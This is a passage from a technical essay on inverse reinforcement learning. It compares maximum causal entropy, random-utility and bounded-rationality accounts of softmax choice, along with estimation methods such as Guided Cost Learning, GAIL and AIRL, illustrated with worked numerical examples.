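"Causal" means that the probability of each action depends only on what has happened so far. If the entropy were conditioned on the whole sequence of states, the model would assume that the operator knows today whether the machine will be worn tomorrow.

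To solve the problem, attach a weight to each feature total. Write $\mu(\pi)$ for the totals under π and $\mu_E$ for the demonstrator's. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,w) = H(\pi) + w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\big).$$

For fixed $w$, the term $w\cdot\mu_E$ does not depend on the policy. What remains to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(w\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t) - \log\pi(a_t|s_t)\big)\right],$$

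which is the regularised objective $J_\Omega$ for the reward $r = w\cdot\phi$, with negative Shannon entropy and λ = 1. The solution is therefore the softmax rule applied to soft Q-values, with $w$ set so that the totals match. Each weight is a price: raising the required total of a feature by a small amount lowers the attainable entropy by that amount times the weight. Nothing in the derivation says that the demonstrator cares about these prices. Gleave and Toyer say that the resemblance to the Bellman equations makes it only "(somewhat) justified" to interpret them as reward weights.

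The principle can choose between the two operators whom feature matching could not tell apart, the one who tosses a coin whenever the machine is worn and the one who decides once, at random, whether to be someone who repairs. The coin-tosser's causal entropy is 0.35, since the machine is worn for half a discounted day and each toss contributes log 2. The other operator is unpredictable only on the first worn day, and has a causal entropy of 0.22. Maximum causal entropy selects the coin-tosser. (No finite weights reproduce this policy exactly, because neither operator ever repairs a good machine and softmax gives every action some probability. Ziebart and colleagues assume such cases away.)

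Ziebart and colleagues justify the principle in terms of prediction. A forecaster announces action probabilities, and an adversary then picks the demonstrator's true policy from all those with the observed totals. The forecaster's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happens. They prove that the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case loss. Its probabilities reflect the forecaster's ignorance of the demonstrator's rule, which might well be deterministic. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which extends the method to very large populations of interacting agents, still uses this justification, describing the selected policy as "the least biased explanation of the data".

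The method assumes little about the demonstrator's motives, but it still requires the observer to know the transition probabilities and list the right features. If the operator also cares about noise, but noise is not a listed feature, the method spreads probability over quiet and noisy actions alike.

Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum causal entropy on a simulated helicopter. They took a controller that was optimal for hovering, added noise to its actions, and recorded five flights of 100 time steps. Maximum margin planning performed poorly on these data because no optimal flight under any cost function had the same feature totals as the noisy flights. The controller that was optimal for the cost function learned by maximum causal entropy had a lower true cost than the demonstrations. The added noise was plain error, so the method can be useful even when the demonstrator does not value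 variety.

### Luck mistaken for choice

An earlier version of the method, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), maximised the wrong entropy, that of whole trajectories. Gleave and Toyer show that this equals the causal entropy of the actions plus the entropy of the transitions, so maximising it favours actions whose results are uncertain. The causal version removes the transition term, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy".

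Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe path of two steps, or try a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a state worth −100 the other half. The 2008 model gives each trajectory a probability proportional to the probability of its transitions times the exponential of its reward. Without discounting, the safe path has weight $e$, the shortcut that reaches the goal has weight $\tfrac12 e$, and the shortcut that fails has almost none, so the predicted probability of taking the shortcut is one third. Under maximum causal entropy, the Q-values are 1 for the safe path and −49.5 for the shortcut, so the probability of taking the shortcut is about $10^{-22}$.

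The two models differ in how they value an uncertain next state. Maximum causal entropy uses the average value, $\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. The trajectory version uses $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{V(s')}]$, which is never lower and depends mostly on the best outcomes. Here it equals 1 − log 2, or about 0.31, as if the agent could choose the lucky outcome in exchange for a log 2 reduction in reward. If γ is below about 0.31, the trajectory version predicts that the agent will prefer the shortcut, because the shortcut reaches the goal a step earlier.

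Under this model, the predicted share of shortcuts stays above one third, however bad the bad state is. If a careful demonstrator never takes the shortcut, an observer using the model can explain this only by giving the detour a reward of its own, and so would mistake caution for a liking for the longer path. When transitions are deterministic, their entropy is zero and the two methods agree.

### Payoffs that only the chooser sees

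Economists had derived the softmax rule long before, from a chooser who never errs. In the random utility model that McFadden used in 1973, each action's payoff is $q(a) + \varepsilon(a)$, and only the chooser sees the second part. Perhaps the operator repairs a good machine on a day when a mechanic happens to be on site. Suppose the hidden parts are independent across actions and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale λ, shifted so that its mean is zero:

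$$\Pr(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp\left(-e^{-x/\lambda - c}\right), \qquad c \approx 0.577.$$

The best total payoff is below $x$ only if every action's payoff is below $x$, so the probabilities multiply:

$$\Pr\Big(\max_a\,[q(a)+\varepsilon(a)] \le x\Big) = \prod_a \exp\left(-e^{-(x-q(a))/\lambda - c}\right) = \exp\left(-e^{-(x-L)/\lambda - c}\right),$$

where $L = \lambda\log\sum_a e^{q(a)/\lambda}$. The best payoff has the same distribution as a single hidden part, moved up by $L$. Its average is therefore $L$, which economists call the log-sum value. It is also the conjugate Ω* of negative Shannon entropy.

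The slopes of Ω* are the softmax probabilities. They are also the choice probabilities here, because a small increase in $q(a)$ benefits the chooser only when $a$ is the best action.

Rust's 1987 study of bus engines extended the model to sequences of choices. New hidden payoffs arrive each period, independently of earlier ones, and the chooser sees the current payoffs but not future ones. The average value of a future state is then its log-sum value, which gives the soft Bellman equation. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that Rust's model and the entropy-regularised model produce the same Q-values, policy and distribution of observed trajectories when the hidden payoffs have mean zero and scale 1 and the entropy weight is also 1, and calls the models "statistically indistinguishable".

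Rawat and Rust point out that the entropy term in the economists' model stands for the average hidden payoff of the chosen action. When the chooser takes action $a$, its hidden payoff averages $-\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$, so the average over all choices is λ times the entropy. In the machine example, the hidden payoff averages 0.35 when the operator repairs a worn machine and 1.21 when the operator leaves it worn. It averages 8.07 when the operator repairs a good machine, which is rare because the operator does so only when the hidden payoff from repairing is unusually high. Adding each action's average to its soft Q-value gives the same total for both actions in a state, 2.42 when the machine is worn.

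Much of the machine-learning literature describes the same mathematics as a direct preference for randomising one's actions. Rawat and Rust find this preference hard to motivate, because in the random utility framework people care about a policy only for the rewards it brings, and it isn't clear why anyone would value its entropy.

### Mistakes

Gleave and Toyer give another account of the entropy bonus, as a way to model suboptimal actions as "random mistakes". This description fits soft Q-values badly, because a soft Q-value counts the entropy of later choices as a gain, so a demonstrator who used it would value making random mistakes later.

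Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) uses a more natural model of error. The probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*$ is the ordinary optimal Q-value and α (1/λ in the notation used here) represents the observer's confidence in the demonstrator's skill. Under this model, the demonstrator plans as if all later choices will be perfect, but chooses noisily.

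A small example separates the two kinds of Q-value. All rewards are zero, λ = 1, and there is no discounting. Going left leads to a single ending, while going right leads to a choice between two endings. The ordinary Q-value of both directions is 0, so softmax gives each a probability of 1/2. The soft value of the second choice is log(1 + 1) = log 2. The soft Q-values are therefore 0 for left and log 2 for right, and the probability of going right is

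$$\frac{e^{\log 2}}{e^0 + e^{\log 2}} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Suppose going left leads to one ending and going right leads to a choice between two, all with the same known reward. If the endings also have hidden payoffs, going right is better, because the chooser will later see two payoffs and take the larger one. Someone who merely makes mistakes has no such reason to go right. With $n$ endings on the right, soft Q-values give a probability of $n/(n+1)$ of going right, while ordinary Q-values still give 1/2.

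The inferred rewards also differ. Suppose a demonstrator goes right exactly half the time. An observer who uses ordinary Q-values concludes that the demonstrator is indifferent, while one who uses soft Q-values concludes that going right carries a penalty of log 2 (about 0.69) that offsets the value of the extra choice.

In the machine example, where both states offer two actions, the gap is smaller. At λ = 1, the chance of repairing a worn machine is 73 percent under softmax over ordinary Q-values and 70 percent under softmax over soft Q-values. An observer who saw 70 percent, knew the rewards for running, and assumed the operator made mistakes at λ = 1 would estimate the repair cost at about 3.2 instead of 3. A third kind of operator, who foresees future mistakes and dislikes them, would repair on 75 percent of worn days, because mistakes make it worse to have a worn machine.

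### Costly information and computation

A demonstrator may also choose imperfectly for a good reason, because finding the best action takes effort. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, model a chooser who is unsure of the payoffs and can investigate before deciding. Information costs λ per unit, measured by how much it reduces the chooser's uncertainty. At the optimum, the probability of action $a$ when its true payoff is $v(a)$ is

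$$\pi(a) \propto p_0(a)\,e^{v(a)/\lambda},$$

where $p_0(a)$ is how often the chooser takes the action, averaged over all the payoffs that seemed possible beforehand. If the actions look alike before any investigation, $p_0$ is uniform and the formula reduces to softmax. Otherwise it has the form of the Kullback-Leibler case, with $p_0$ as the reference policy. But the observer can't choose this reference policy freely, because it depends on what the chooser believed at the start.

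Rawat and Rust caution that this is a model of a single decision. In a sequence of decisions, what the chooser learns today is still useful tomorrow, so the chooser's beliefs must be part of the state. An operator who inspected the machine yesterday may behave differently from one who did not, even if the machine is in the same condition. The result therefore does not directly support the soft Bellman equation, in which the state is only the machine's condition. Extending the result to sequences of decisions would require a larger model that tracks beliefs, as in the multi-armed bandit problem, where a gambler learns which slot machine pays best by playing them.

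In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and co-authors (2015) instead penalise computation, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a default policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite this work when they describe entropy regularisation as a model of an expert's bounded rationality.

An agent with limited deliberation could produce softmax choices by a simple procedure. It draws an action from the default policy, accepts it with probability $e^{(q(a)-q_{\max})/\lambda}$, and draws again if it rejects it. Suppose the machine is worn, the default policy is uniform, and the soft Q-values are 2.07 for "repair" and 1.21 for "run". The operator always accepts "repair" when it is drawn and accepts "run" 42 percent of the time. The operator therefore chooses "repair" 70 percent of the time, after an average of 1.4 draws. At a lower temperature $\lambda$, the operator would accept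 "run" less often and need more draws on average.

An entropy bonus and a penalty for departing from a uniform default differ by $\lambda \log n$ in a state with $n$ actions. If every state has the same number of actions, this difference is constant and doesn't affect behaviour. It does affect behaviour in the example with three endings. Choosing evenly between the two endings on the right doesn't depart from the default, so that choice has a value of 0 and the agent goes right with probability 1/2. Modelling the noise as costly computation, with a uniform default in each state, therefore gives the same probability here as modelling it as mistakes, even though the agent plans with soft Q-values.

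### The red bus and the blue bus

Under softmax, the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on their own Q-values:

$$\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)} = e^{(Q(s,a)-Q(s,b))/\lambda}.$$

Adding or removing a third action doesn't change this ratio, as long as the two Q-values stay the same. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, and they usually illustrate its flaw with an example about buses.

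A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The commuter would probably still drive half the time and split the remaining trips between the buses. But softmax predicts one third for each option, because it keeps the car and the red bus equally likely and gives the blue bus the same probability as the red one.

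The fault can also distort an inferred reward. Suppose an observer sees frequencies of 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus, and fits a softmax rule. The car's inferred reward is then λ log 2 higher than that of either bus. If the company withdraws the blue bus, the observer will predict that the commuter drives two thirds of the time, when the true figure is one half.

The source of the fault depends on how softmax is explained. With hidden payoffs, it comes from assuming independence across actions. Whatever makes the commuter dislike buses on a given morning applies to both colours, so their hidden payoffs should be correlated. Under rational inattention the problem disappears, because a chooser who knows that the buses are identical divides the old $p_0$ between them. If the variation consists of slips, one third may even be right, since someone who presses buttons carelessly on a ticket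 machine will press "bus" more often if there are two such buttons.

Sequential models have the same problem. The example with left and right is the commuter's choice in two stages, where left is the car and right leads to a choice of bus colour. Soft Q-values still give each of the three endings a probability of one third, so splitting the decision into stages doesn't help. Ordinary Q-values give the car 1/2 and each bus 1/4, but only because the tree groups the buses together. If an observer listed all three options at the first step, ordinary Q-values would also give each one a probability of one third.

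### Which regularisers can hidden payoffs explain?

The link between hidden payoffs and regularisers extends beyond the Gumbel distribution. For any distribution of hidden payoffs, the chooser's average best payoff,

$$W(q) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\,\big(q(a)+\varepsilon(a)\big)\Big],$$

is a convex function of $q$, because it averages maxima of linear functions. By the same argument as before, its slopes are the choice probabilities. Hofbauer and Sandholm showed in 2002 that if the hidden payoffs have a positive density everywhere, there is a convex regulariser that yields exactly these probabilities. It is the convex conjugate of $W$, and its value at $p$ is minus the largest average hidden payoff that a chooser could collect while choosing with frequencies $p$. Correlated hidden payoffs, such as those of the two buses, therefore lead to a regulariser other than Shannon entropy. Chiong,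 Galichon and Shum (2016), in *Duality in Dynamic Discrete-Choice Models*, use this relation to compute differences in Q-values from choice frequencies when the hidden payoffs are not Gumbel.

The converse fails because hidden payoffs restrict behaviour in a way that a convex regulariser need not. When the second action improves, the demonstrator switches to it on the occasions when the first action was best and the second was close behind. If the third action has already improved, the demonstrator has already switched to it on some of those occasions. Improving the second action therefore never draws more choices away from the first after the third has improved than it would have before.

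The Tsallis regulariser with $q = 2$ and $k = 1$ violates this restriction when there are four actions. Let the Q-values be 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, which give probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Raising the second Q-value by 0.24 lowers the first action's probability by 0.03. If we instead begin by raising the third Q-value by 1 from the original values, the probabilities become 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 and 0. Raising the second Q-value by 0.24 then lowers the first action's probability by 0.04, because the fourth action's probability is already zero and cannot fall further. No distribution of hidden payoffs can produce this pattern.

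With only two actions, as in the machine example, hidden payoffs can explain the same regulariser if the difference between the two payoffs is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2. So whether hidden payoffs can justify a regulariser may depend on how many actions there are.

Hofbauer and Sandholm's counterexample is $\Omega(p) = -\sum_a \log p(a)$ with four or more actions. This regulariser is steep, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theory applies. An observer can use it to recover a reward, but can't justify using it by saying that the demonstrator maximises exactly and merely sees more than the observer does.

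Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study regularisers that sum a convex function of each action's probability, a class that includes Shannon and Tsallis entropy. They show that the resulting behaviour can come from someone who chooses probabilities cautiously because they are unsure of their own preferences. They also give conditions on choices from different sets of options that hold exactly when behaviour has this form. One of these is a weaker version of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

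### What does the temperature measure?

Under least commitment, λ has no meaning of its own, because the derivation sets it to 1 and the feature weights adjust to the randomness of the data. With hidden payoffs, λ measures how much the payoffs vary in ways the observer can't see. The standard deviation of each hidden payoff is about 1.28λ. For the machine at λ = 1, this is a little under half the cost of a repair, and someone who knows the workshop could judge whether that is plausible. If the randomness comes from mistakes, λ measures the demonstrator's carelessness. If it comes from limits on information or computation, λ is the reward the demonstrator gives up for each unit of information or computation used.

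These meanings matter when the observer uses the fitted model in a new setting. Training the operator should lower λ if the variation comes from mistakes, and a better diagnostic instrument should lower it if information is costly. Neither change would have much effect if the operator skips repairs for good reasons that the observer cannot see. Assuming that λ stays the same in the new setting is therefore separate from assuming that the reward does. Whether people's choices follow any of these patterns is an empirical question.

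### Is the variation worth anything to the demonstrator?

Suppose the machine's owner considers requiring the operator to always run a good machine and always repair a worn one. Starting with a good machine, this fixed schedule earns 10. The operator who repairs on 70 percent of worn days earns 9.86 in plain reward plus 0.28 from the entropy term, for a total of 10.14.

If the entropy term stands for hidden payoffs, the 0.28 is real value. The operator skips repairs on days when they are unusually inconvenient, and the schedule makes the operator worse off by 0.14 because it removes that freedom. If the skipped repairs are mistakes, the observed frequencies are the same, but the 0.28 benefits nobody and the schedule is an improvement of 0.14.

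With costly computation, whether the operator gains from the schedule depends on how it changes the cost of deliberation. Relative to a uniform default, the operator spends about 1.11 on deliberation, which leaves a net value of 8.75. The operator gains more than 1.2 if following a schedule takes no thought, but loses 0.14, as with hidden payoffs, if overriding the default remains as hard as before. Under least commitment, the entropy measures the observer's uncertainty, so it should not enter the operator's welfare.

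The same disagreement arises when someone adds an option. If a car and a red bus both have a Q-value of 0, independent hidden payoffs give the commuter an average payoff of λ log 2. Adding a blue bus that differs from the red one only in colour raises it to λ log 3, a gain of about 0.41λ. An analyst who treats the choices as mistakes would count no gain.

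## How is the reward estimated from a finite set of demonstrations?

An observer rarely knows the demonstrator's choice probabilities and usually has only a set of recorded trajectories. In most problems these miss many states, so the observer cannot apply the inversion formula state by state. Estimation methods instead pick a family of rewards, compute the behaviour that a candidate reward would produce, and adjust the reward until that behaviour resembles the recorded trajectories.

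### Observed counts minus predicted counts

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r = w\cdot\phi$, and the demonstrator follows the softmax rule with λ = 1. Then $\log\pi_w(a|s) = Q_w(s,a) - V_w(s)$. If we write out $Q_w$ and add these terms along the demonstrator's trajectories, with discounting, each next-state value cancels on average against the value of the state that follows, as in the proof of potential shaping. The expected discounted log-likelihood of the demonstrator's choices is therefore

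$$L(w) = w\cdot\mu_E - \mathbb{E}[V_w(s_0)],$$

where $\mu_E$ again lists the demonstrator's feature totals. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, derive the same expression for rewards that need not be linear.

The value $V_w(s_0)$ is the largest total of reward plus entropy that any policy can reach. A small change in $w$ also changes the best policy, but this has no first-order effect on the total because the policy was already optimal. The slope of the expected value is therefore the list of feature totals under the predicted policy, $\mu(\pi_w)$, and

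$$\nabla L(w) = \mu_E - \mu(\pi_w).$$

The gradient is the demonstrator's feature counts minus the counts expected under the current reward. The two are equal at the maximum, which is the constraint that maximum causal entropy starts from. The function $L$ is concave because $V_w$ is a maximum of functions linear in $w$, so an algorithm that climbs it can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

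The basic algorithm repeats three steps. A backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights, which gives the policy. A forward pass starts from the initial states and follows the policy and the transition probabilities, adding up discounted visits to get $\mu(\pi_w)$. The weights then move a small distance along the gradient.

In the earlier machine example, the operator starts with a good machine and λ = 1. The observer knows the rewards for running the machine but not the penalty for a repair. The operator makes 0.319 discounted repairs on average. With an initial weight of −1 on repairs and a step size of 20, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

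| Weight on repairs | Predicted repairs | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.376 | −0.057 |
| −2.14 | 0.351 | −0.031 |
| −2.76 | 0.329 | −0.010 |

The next weight is −2.96, and the sequence approaches the true value of −3.

### Luck in the record

With a limited number of trajectories, the observer must choose between two versions of this objective. One replaces $\mu_E$ with the totals averaged over the recorded trajectories. The other maximises the likelihood of each recorded choice, given the state in which the operator made it. The two versions agree when data are unlimited, or when transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed. Otherwise they can differ, because the recorded totals depend partly on chance in the transitions or the starting state.

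Suppose that, by chance, the machine in the record wore out after 60 percent of the days on which it ran in good condition, instead of 50 percent, while the operator chose exactly as usual in each state. The repair total rises to 0.366 because the machine was worn more often. An observer who matches totals would infer a cost of only about 1.5 to explain the extra repairs. Maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices still gives a cost of 3, because the likelihood compares repairs only with the other choices in the same state.

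Zeng and colleagues prefer matching totals. They argue that the likelihood of the recorded choices contains an extra error from the sampled transitions, so its value approximates $L$ less accurately. That seems right, but the example shows that the reward that maximises this likelihood can still be the better estimate. Matching totals has a computational advantage because its objective stays concave for linear rewards. Zeng and colleagues note that the likelihood of the recorded choices is not concave for one group of buses in Rust's 1987 data.

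They also bound the sampling error. If rewards lie between 0 and $C$, then for any given reward the objective computed from $N$ trajectories is, with probability above $1-\delta$, within

$$\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of $L$. For the machine, whose rewards span 10, a thousand trajectories give a bound of 0.86 at 95 percent confidence. The maximum of $L$ itself is about −0.28, so the guarantee is very loose here.

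### Routes in Pittsburgh and in Google Maps

The basic algorithm needs known transition probabilities and a state space small enough to visit in full on every round. Road maps suit it well because a driver who turns left ends up on the street to the left, and each road segment leads to only a few others.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues applied their 2008 method to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They used the version that treats chance outcomes as if the agent had chosen them, but this doesn't matter when transitions are deterministic. Rawat and Rust report that the method correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of paths in a holdout sample. That figure appears to be the average overlap between predicted and actual routes, not the share of routes predicted exactly, so it isn't comparable with the exact-match figures below.

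Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied the same approach to a road network with 200 million states. In this route-preference system, mentioned earlier, the states are road segments, the actions are turns, and the trip ends at the destination. To make the computation feasible, they divided the world into regions and fitted a separate reward in each. They also started the backward pass from the value of the best path to the destination, which an ordinary shortest-path algorithm finds quickly, so it needed fewer rounds of updating.

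Google had a practical reason to learn rewards rather than policies. A table of rewards needs one entry for each turn, while a table of policies needs one for each turn and each destination. Google can compute the rewards once, store them, and search for the single highest-reward route when a traveller asks for directions. The method therefore assumes softmax behaviour only during fitting.

Their algorithm has a parameter $H$, the number of upcoming choices that it treats as noisy. After $H$ steps, the modelled driver takes the best path. The algorithm becomes maximum margin planning when $H = 0$, Ramachandran and Amir's model of mistakes when $H = 1$, and maximum entropy with soft Q-values when $H$ is unlimited. The comparison therefore tests the choice models from the previous section at large scale. Each method exactly predicted the following percentages of driving routes in a set of metropolitan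 areas.

| Method | Linear reward | Sparse linear reward | Neural network plus sparse linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin ($H = 0$) | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
| Softmax over ordinary Q-values ($H = 1$) | 45.2 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy (unlimited $H$) | 45.2 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| Adjustable $H$ | 45.5 | 49.3 | 50.3 |

Assuming that drivers make mistakes, rather than that they anticipate their own later variation, changes route prediction by at most 0.2 points, while a more flexible reward adds about 5 points. The choice between these two accounts of noise therefore hardly matters for predicting routes, although we can't infer from this which one gives the truer reward.

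Accuracy is also a limited test of a model of random choice. Under maximum entropy, the sparse linear reward matched more routes than the linear one, but it gave very low probability to routes that drivers took. Its average negative log-likelihood was 26.7, compared with 4.4 for the linear reward.

For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8 percent with a hand-designed reward, based on travel time and penalties, to 49.6 percent with a learned one, a relative gain of about 16 percent. The often-quoted upper figure of 24 percent is for two-wheelers, for which Barnes and colleagues had no worldwide data, so calling both figures global is too generous. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation. Presumably many of them were following a suggested route, so the data would reflect the old routing system as well as the drivers' preferences.

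### Sampling trajectories

A robot arm has continuous positions and speeds, so no algorithm can list all its states. An algorithm can instead approximate the problem around each demonstrated trajectory, as Levine and Koltun do, or estimate the predicted feature totals from a sample.

Guided Cost Learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, takes the second approach. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the maximum entropy model gives each trajectory τ from a given start a probability proportional to $e^{r(\tau)}$, where $r(\tau)$ is its total reward. Drawing from this distribution directly is hard. The algorithm instead draws trajectories from some other policy, which produces them with probability $q(\tau)$, and gives each one the weight

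$$\frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{q(\tau)}.$$

Suppose there are two routes, with total rewards of 0 and −1, and the sampling policy takes each half the time. The weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.37, so the first route has a probability of 73 percent in the weighted sample, the same as under the model. The weighting works poorly if the sampling policy almost never takes the routes that are most probable under the model, because a few rare draws then have nearly all the weight. The algorithm therefore keeps training the sampling policy to get a high total reward under the current estimate.

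Rawat and Rust describe two further changes. A neural network replaces the hand-written list of features. The algorithm also improves the sampling policy for only a few iterations before each reward update, because solving the whole control problem every time would take too long.

### A game against a discriminator

A flexible reward can exploit accidents in a small record. If the demonstrator happened to visit one state slightly more often than the learner, a large enough reward for that state makes the difference look enormous. One remedy is to subtract a convex penalty ψ from the fit, so that the observer chooses the reward by solving

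$$\max_r\left\{\mathbb{E}_{d_E}[r] - \max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[r] + \lambda H(\pi)\big) - \psi(r)\right\}.$$

Here $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ are the occupancy measures of the demonstrator and the learner, scaled to sum to 1, and $H$ is causal entropy on the same scale. Unlike Ω, ψ belongs to the observer's method. Exchanging the order of the two maximisations turns the problem into

$$\min_\pi\left\{\psi^*(d_E - d_\pi) - \lambda H(\pi)\right\}, \qquad \psi^*(x) = \max_r\{\langle x,r\rangle - \psi(r)\}.$$

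The penalty on the reward has become a measure of distance between the two occupancy measures. With no penalty, any mismatch costs an infinite amount, so the learner must copy the record exactly. If the penalty is a quarter of the squared reward, averaged over the demonstrations, the maximum over $r$ is

$$\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(d_E(s,a)-d_\pi(s,a)\big)^2}{d_E(s,a)},$$

which is the χ² divergence. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work through this correspondence in the other direction, from a divergence to the function that it applies to the reward.

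Ho and Ermon's Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning, or GAIL (2016), uses a penalty that produces the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. After substituting $r = -\log(1-D)$, the problem becomes a game:

$$\min_\pi\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{d_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

The discriminator $D$ is a classifier that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator. The learner uses reinforcement learning to make its own pairs hard to distinguish from the demonstrator's. The algorithm needs only samples from the demonstrator and the learner, so it works without a formula for the transition probabilities, but the learner must be able to act in the environment or a simulator.

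The best discriminator is $D = d_E/(d_E+d_\pi)$. In the four-action problem from earlier, suppose the demonstrator's probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the learner starts by choosing uniformly. The rewards are then 0.34, 0.59, 0.79 and 0.96, which push the learner towards the fourth action. If the learner reaches the demonstrator's probabilities, $D$ is ½ for every action and all four rewards equal log 2. With a positive λ, the learner stops slightly short of this point. The reward is a training signal for one particular learner, and it contains no information about what the demonstrator wanted once imitation succeeds.

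### Keeping the reward after the game

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, by Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), gives the discriminator a special form so that a reward remains at the end:

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a|s)}, \qquad f = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Because the learner's policy appears in the denominator, $f$ must equal $\log\pi_E$ when the learner matches the demonstrator and $D$ is ½. The log of any policy is a reward that fits that policy, and optimising it only leads to imitation. The function $h$ is meant to absorb the potential-shaping part of $f$, leaving the demonstrator's immediate reward in $g$.

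According to Rawat and Rust, Fu and colleagues prove that this separation works, up to a constant, if transitions are deterministic and both the true reward and $g$ depend only on the state. The operator's machine violates the first two conditions because it wears out at random and repairs cost money, which makes the reward depend on the action. If $g$ may also depend on the action, a change in $g$ can offset a change in $h$, and the data can't be used to determine which combination is right.

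Fu and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, by disabling two of its legs after training. A policy from GAIL failed completely, but an agent trained from scratch on the AIRL reward learned to crawl.

Jeon and colleagues extend AIRL to other regularisers. Their algorithm, regularised adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (RAIRL), replaces $\log\pi$ in the discriminator by the reward $t(s,a;\pi)$ that their inversion formula gives for the learner's current policy. For a given learner, the best reward estimate is then

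$$\hat r(s,a) = t(s,a;\pi) + \log\frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_\pi(s,a)}.$$

The second term disappears when the learner matches the demonstrator, leaving $t(s,a;\pi_E)$. Until then, the estimate also reflects the learner's errors. The correct answer is known in advance in this set-up, so Jeon and colleagues could check the recovered reward as well as the behaviour. They ran each experiment five times.

The experiment on the four-action problem compared an ordinary neural network for the reward with one that computes the reward from a fitted probability distribution, using the formula for $t$. Both recovered the original demonstrator's rewards. A second demonstrator never took the first two actions and took the others with probabilities ⅓ and ⅔. For this demonstrator, the ordinary network got the rewards wrong for the two unused actions, for which it had no samples late in training, while the distribution-based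 network got them right.

That success means little if the regulariser is Tsallis entropy with $q = 2$ and $k = 1$. The formula then assigns the unused actions a reward of −1.56, but the demonstrator would also avoid them at any lower reward. The network outputs −1.56 because of how it is built, without any evidence about the unused actions.

The next test, Bermuda World, is a plane on which an agent starts somewhere along a line and moves in one of eight directions. The demonstrator heads for three targets and chooses randomly among its options. Jeon and colleagues gave the algorithm 1,000 demonstrations. They then trained new agents from scratch on the recovered reward and measured how far the agents' choice probabilities were from the demonstrator's. Both kinds of network imitated about equally well during the game, but the distribution-based reward was better for training new agents.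 Temperatures of 5 and 10 also gave better rewards than the value of 1 built into AIRL.

With this many demonstrations, estimating a reward did not improve imitation. At best, the agents came about as close to the demonstrator as behavioural cloning did, which fits a policy directly to the recorded state-action pairs by supervised learning, without estimating a reward.

For continuous control, Jeon and colleagues tested RAIRL on four simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with 100 demonstrations each and Tsallis regularisers with $q$ = 1, 1.5 and 2 ($q = 1$ gives Shannon entropy). On three of the robots, RAIRL matched the demonstrator's score with every regulariser. On the ant, it still fell short after two million steps, and the ordinary network clearly outperformed the distribution-based one, although it had done worse in the simpler problems. Policies with equal scores still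 behaved differently. In most cases, the learner's action probabilities were closest to the demonstrator's with $q = 2$ and furthest away with Shannon entropy.

In the harder test, Jeon and colleagues trained new agents on the recovered rewards, and the agents' behaviour did not move properly towards the demonstrator's. They suspect a numerical cause. A probability density over continuous actions has no upper limit, whereas the probability of a discrete action can't exceed 1, so the training signal can vary wildly. A learner had matched the demonstrator's score during the game, but another learner trained on the final reward could not, so imitation scores alone are weak evidence that an algorithm has found a usable reward.

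### One policy step, one reward step

Zeng and colleagues return to maximum likelihood and drop the discriminator. The expensive part of the basic algorithm is solving the control problem again after every change to the reward. Economists meet the same cost in the nested fixed point method, and some avoid it by estimating choice probabilities first. Zeng and colleagues instead improve the policy once, by applying softmax to an estimate of its current soft Q-values. They then draw one trajectory from the record and one from the new policy, and move the reward parameters along the difference between the two gradients:

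$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta r(s_t^E,a_t^E;\theta) - \sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta r(s_t,a_t;\theta)\right].$$

For a linear reward, the bracketed term is a noisy estimate of the observed feature totals minus the predicted ones. The policy always lags slightly behind the current reward, but it approaches the optimum quickly when the reward is fixed, so small reward updates keep it close to optimal.

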